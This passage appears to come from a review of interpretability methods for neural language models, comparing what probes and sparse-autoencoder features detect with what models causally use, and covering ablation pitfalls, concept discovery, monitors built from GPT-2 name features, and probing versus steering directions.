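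The large effects are uncertain too, because the procedure removes so much. To erase grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then tried two more precise methods, which removed only 41 directions to erase grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 79% with one and 87% with the other, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but much less than the original accuracy of 7% suggests.

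### A small effect doesn't prove that information is unused

An ablation that removes too little can be as misleading as one that removes too much. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a network stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). A new probe can still read y from the second copy, and if the network uses that copy, its output won't change. Someone who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use y.

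Jiang found the same problem in trained networks, on tasks such as counting open brackets. After Jiang ablated one probe's direction, a new probe usually recovered the original accuracy. When Jiang kept removing directions until linear probes failed, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, compared with less than 3% when random directions were removed.

The same caution applies to Sharma, Dawes and Raval's *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a study of small transformers that close brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but on harder versions of the task, ablating the probes' directions for depth did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. However, further experiments indicated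 that the depth directions helped determine where the model attended, so calling them "decodable but unused" overstates the case.

Comparing the features that a probe reads with the features that the model uses is more informative. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions falsely, then ranked SAE features both by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", as estimated from gradients. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

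Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Ablating equally large groups changed 6% if the features ranked highly only for the probe, and 1% if they were random. The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest. With 28 features in each group, ablation then changed 12%, 9% and 1% of the answers, respectively.

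### Do causal findings generalise better?

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability claims need causal evidence if they are to hold beyond the examples tested. They distinguish three kinds of claim, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** certain activations predict whether the model refuses.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, on average, over the prompts tested.
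- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for a claim higher on the list doesn't justify the claims below it. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. For many of these, that reading depends on an ambiguous verb such as "encodes", so the figure does not mean that half of the findings are wrong.

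Causal evidence might generalise better than correlational evidence. Suppose the requests a model refuses in a researcher's data all happen to be long, and the rest are short. A probe could predict these refusals perfectly by detecting length, then fail on short harmful requests. If the researcher ablated the length feature and the model still refused, they would discover the mistake before anyone relied on the probe.

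An alternative is to judge interpretability methods by their performance on practical tasks, whether or not they uncover the model's real variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. For example, the probe for length would do well on a benchmark made only of long harmful requests.

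However, intervening is not enough to isolate a feature. If positive reviews in the data are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, steering may change sentiment and topic together. A researcher can separate the two only with examples in which one varies without the other.

### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Some uses of features don't involve explaining or changing a network's behaviour. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, recommend SAEs more for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't specify in advance that it will answer the question. Surprise is a familiar concept, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

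When the researcher already knows the concept, simpler methods often work better. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's original activations. This is unsurprising, since an SAE only approximates those activations and can't add information about the concept. In *AxBench*, asking the model for the concept also scored higher than steering it with SAE features.

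SAEs have an advantage when researchers need a list of candidate concepts. In the headline study, the researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Anyone can then label headlines for the described concept and check whether it predicts clicks, without using the activations again. A feature that misses some examples is a smaller problem here than in a monitor, because the later check can reveal the error.

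Here the feature doesn't need to affect the output of the network that produced the representations, because the question is about headlines. The correlation still doesn't show that surprise causes people to click.

Another of their examples does need causal evidence. When a language model wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended in that word. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and the researchers ran interventions to confirm it. So even when an SAE discovers an unknown concept, the concept's effect on the output matters if the researcher wants to explain the model's behaviour.

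Peng and colleagues don't rule out better results for known concepts. They also acknowledge that some researchers may think that acting on known concepts is the more important problem.

### Features for names in GPT-2

Munigety found at least one feature in GPT-2 for each of the 16 names in the prompts, and these features allow a direct comparison of detection and importance. For example, the "Mary" feature is strongly active when Mary is the right answer and only weakly active when Mary is the other person.

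Ten of these features separated the test cases perfectly when used as monitors. But each test compared 50 prompts where the name was the right answer with 200 prompts that did not contain the name, so a program that searched for the name would have done equally well. Prompts where the name belonged to the other person would make a harder test. The features might pass it, since their activations averaged 0 to 7 on such prompts and 30 to 52 when the name was the answer.

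Munigety also estimated that such a monitor could save a customer-service system 99% of the cost of addressing replies to the wrong person. That estimate assumes that the monitor detects mistakes, but in the tests it only had to detect a name that was the right answer.

The features had perfect scores as monitors, but each had a limited effect on the output. Ablating one feature reduced the right name's lead over the other name, normally about 3.8 logits, by an average of 0.67. GPT-2 still got 98% of the answers right without all fifteen name features, probably because of redundancy.

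Munigety then reworded the prompts. "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" became "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a book to". The table compares the results.

| Measure | Usual wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations of the ten features | 28 to 52 | 27 to 44 |
| Separation of test cases (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average logit lead lost by ablating a feature | 0.89 | 0.42 |
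| Effect restored by patching the main attention head | 1.02 | 0.96 |

The features still detected the names, but their effect fell by about half. The size of this fall is uncertain because the study gives two figures for the effect with the usual wording, 0.67 and 0.89, and the fall is only 37% if measured from the lower one. The effect of the feature for "Sid" was 0.34 in one experiment and 0.85 in another.

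Even so, the result of an intervention on one form of prompt may not hold for another. The main attention head kept nearly all of its effect, so the causal finding about the head generalised better than the findings about individual features.

A monitor limited to the ten features could also miss new names, because none of the ten was the most active feature on names outside the original 16, such as Anna and Mark.

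The study also reports that the most selective features had smaller effects. Selectivity here is a feature's average activation when its name is the answer, divided by its average activation when the same name is the other person. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, but with only ten features, unrelated measures would give a correlation at least that strong about 9% of the time. Without the two most selective features, it shrinks to about −0.24. Munigety says that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but the study's table contradicts this. The feature for "Adam" was the third most selective, and its effect of 0.52 was larger than the 0.41 of the least selective feature, for "Dan".

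All of these results come from one author's study of one small model. The SAE had only 1,024 features and learned them from 2,000 prompts with nearly the same wording. A larger SAE trained on varied text might find features with stronger or more stable effects.

### What each purpose requires

A feature used for **detection** doesn't have to affect the output, but it has to be accurate on the inputs where people will use it, including near misses and new wordings. If a monitor is meant to track the model's decisions, though, its readings should change when the decisions do. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating the features that the probe and the model shared changed many answers but moved the probe's reading by only about 5%. A monitor based on that probe might not have detected the changed answers.

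To explain a behaviour, a researcher needs to find features that affect it and work out what those features do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate the difference between having an effect and having a known function with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but their singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came from disturbing other regions as well, so it didn't show what the silenced region contributes. For a network, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a feature performs, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same after altering the feature.

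**Intervention** requires a reliable effect with acceptable side effects. It can work through a pathway the network does not normally use, even though an explanation based on that pathway would be false. The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor choice for steering. Suppose a concept raises two coordinates by 1 each, but other factors give the first a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. If the two vary independently, the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 1/9), so it relies mainly on the first coordinate. The average difference between texts with and without the concept is (1, 1). If later layers use both coordinates equally, a push along (1, 1) has more effect than an equally long push along (1, 1/9).

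Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. To compare steering effects, they set the strength for each direction so that all of them changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. At the main layer, the best probe was never the best steering direction. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the average difference as the best probes were.

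The purpose also determines how precisely a basis has to separate concepts. According to Joshi and colleagues, a linear classifier still works if the basis mixes the features in any invertible linear way, because the classifier can undo the mixing. Steering needs directions that separate a concept from others, but related features within that concept can stay mixed. Editing a single fact requires each feature to be separate, since changing a mixture would change other facts too.
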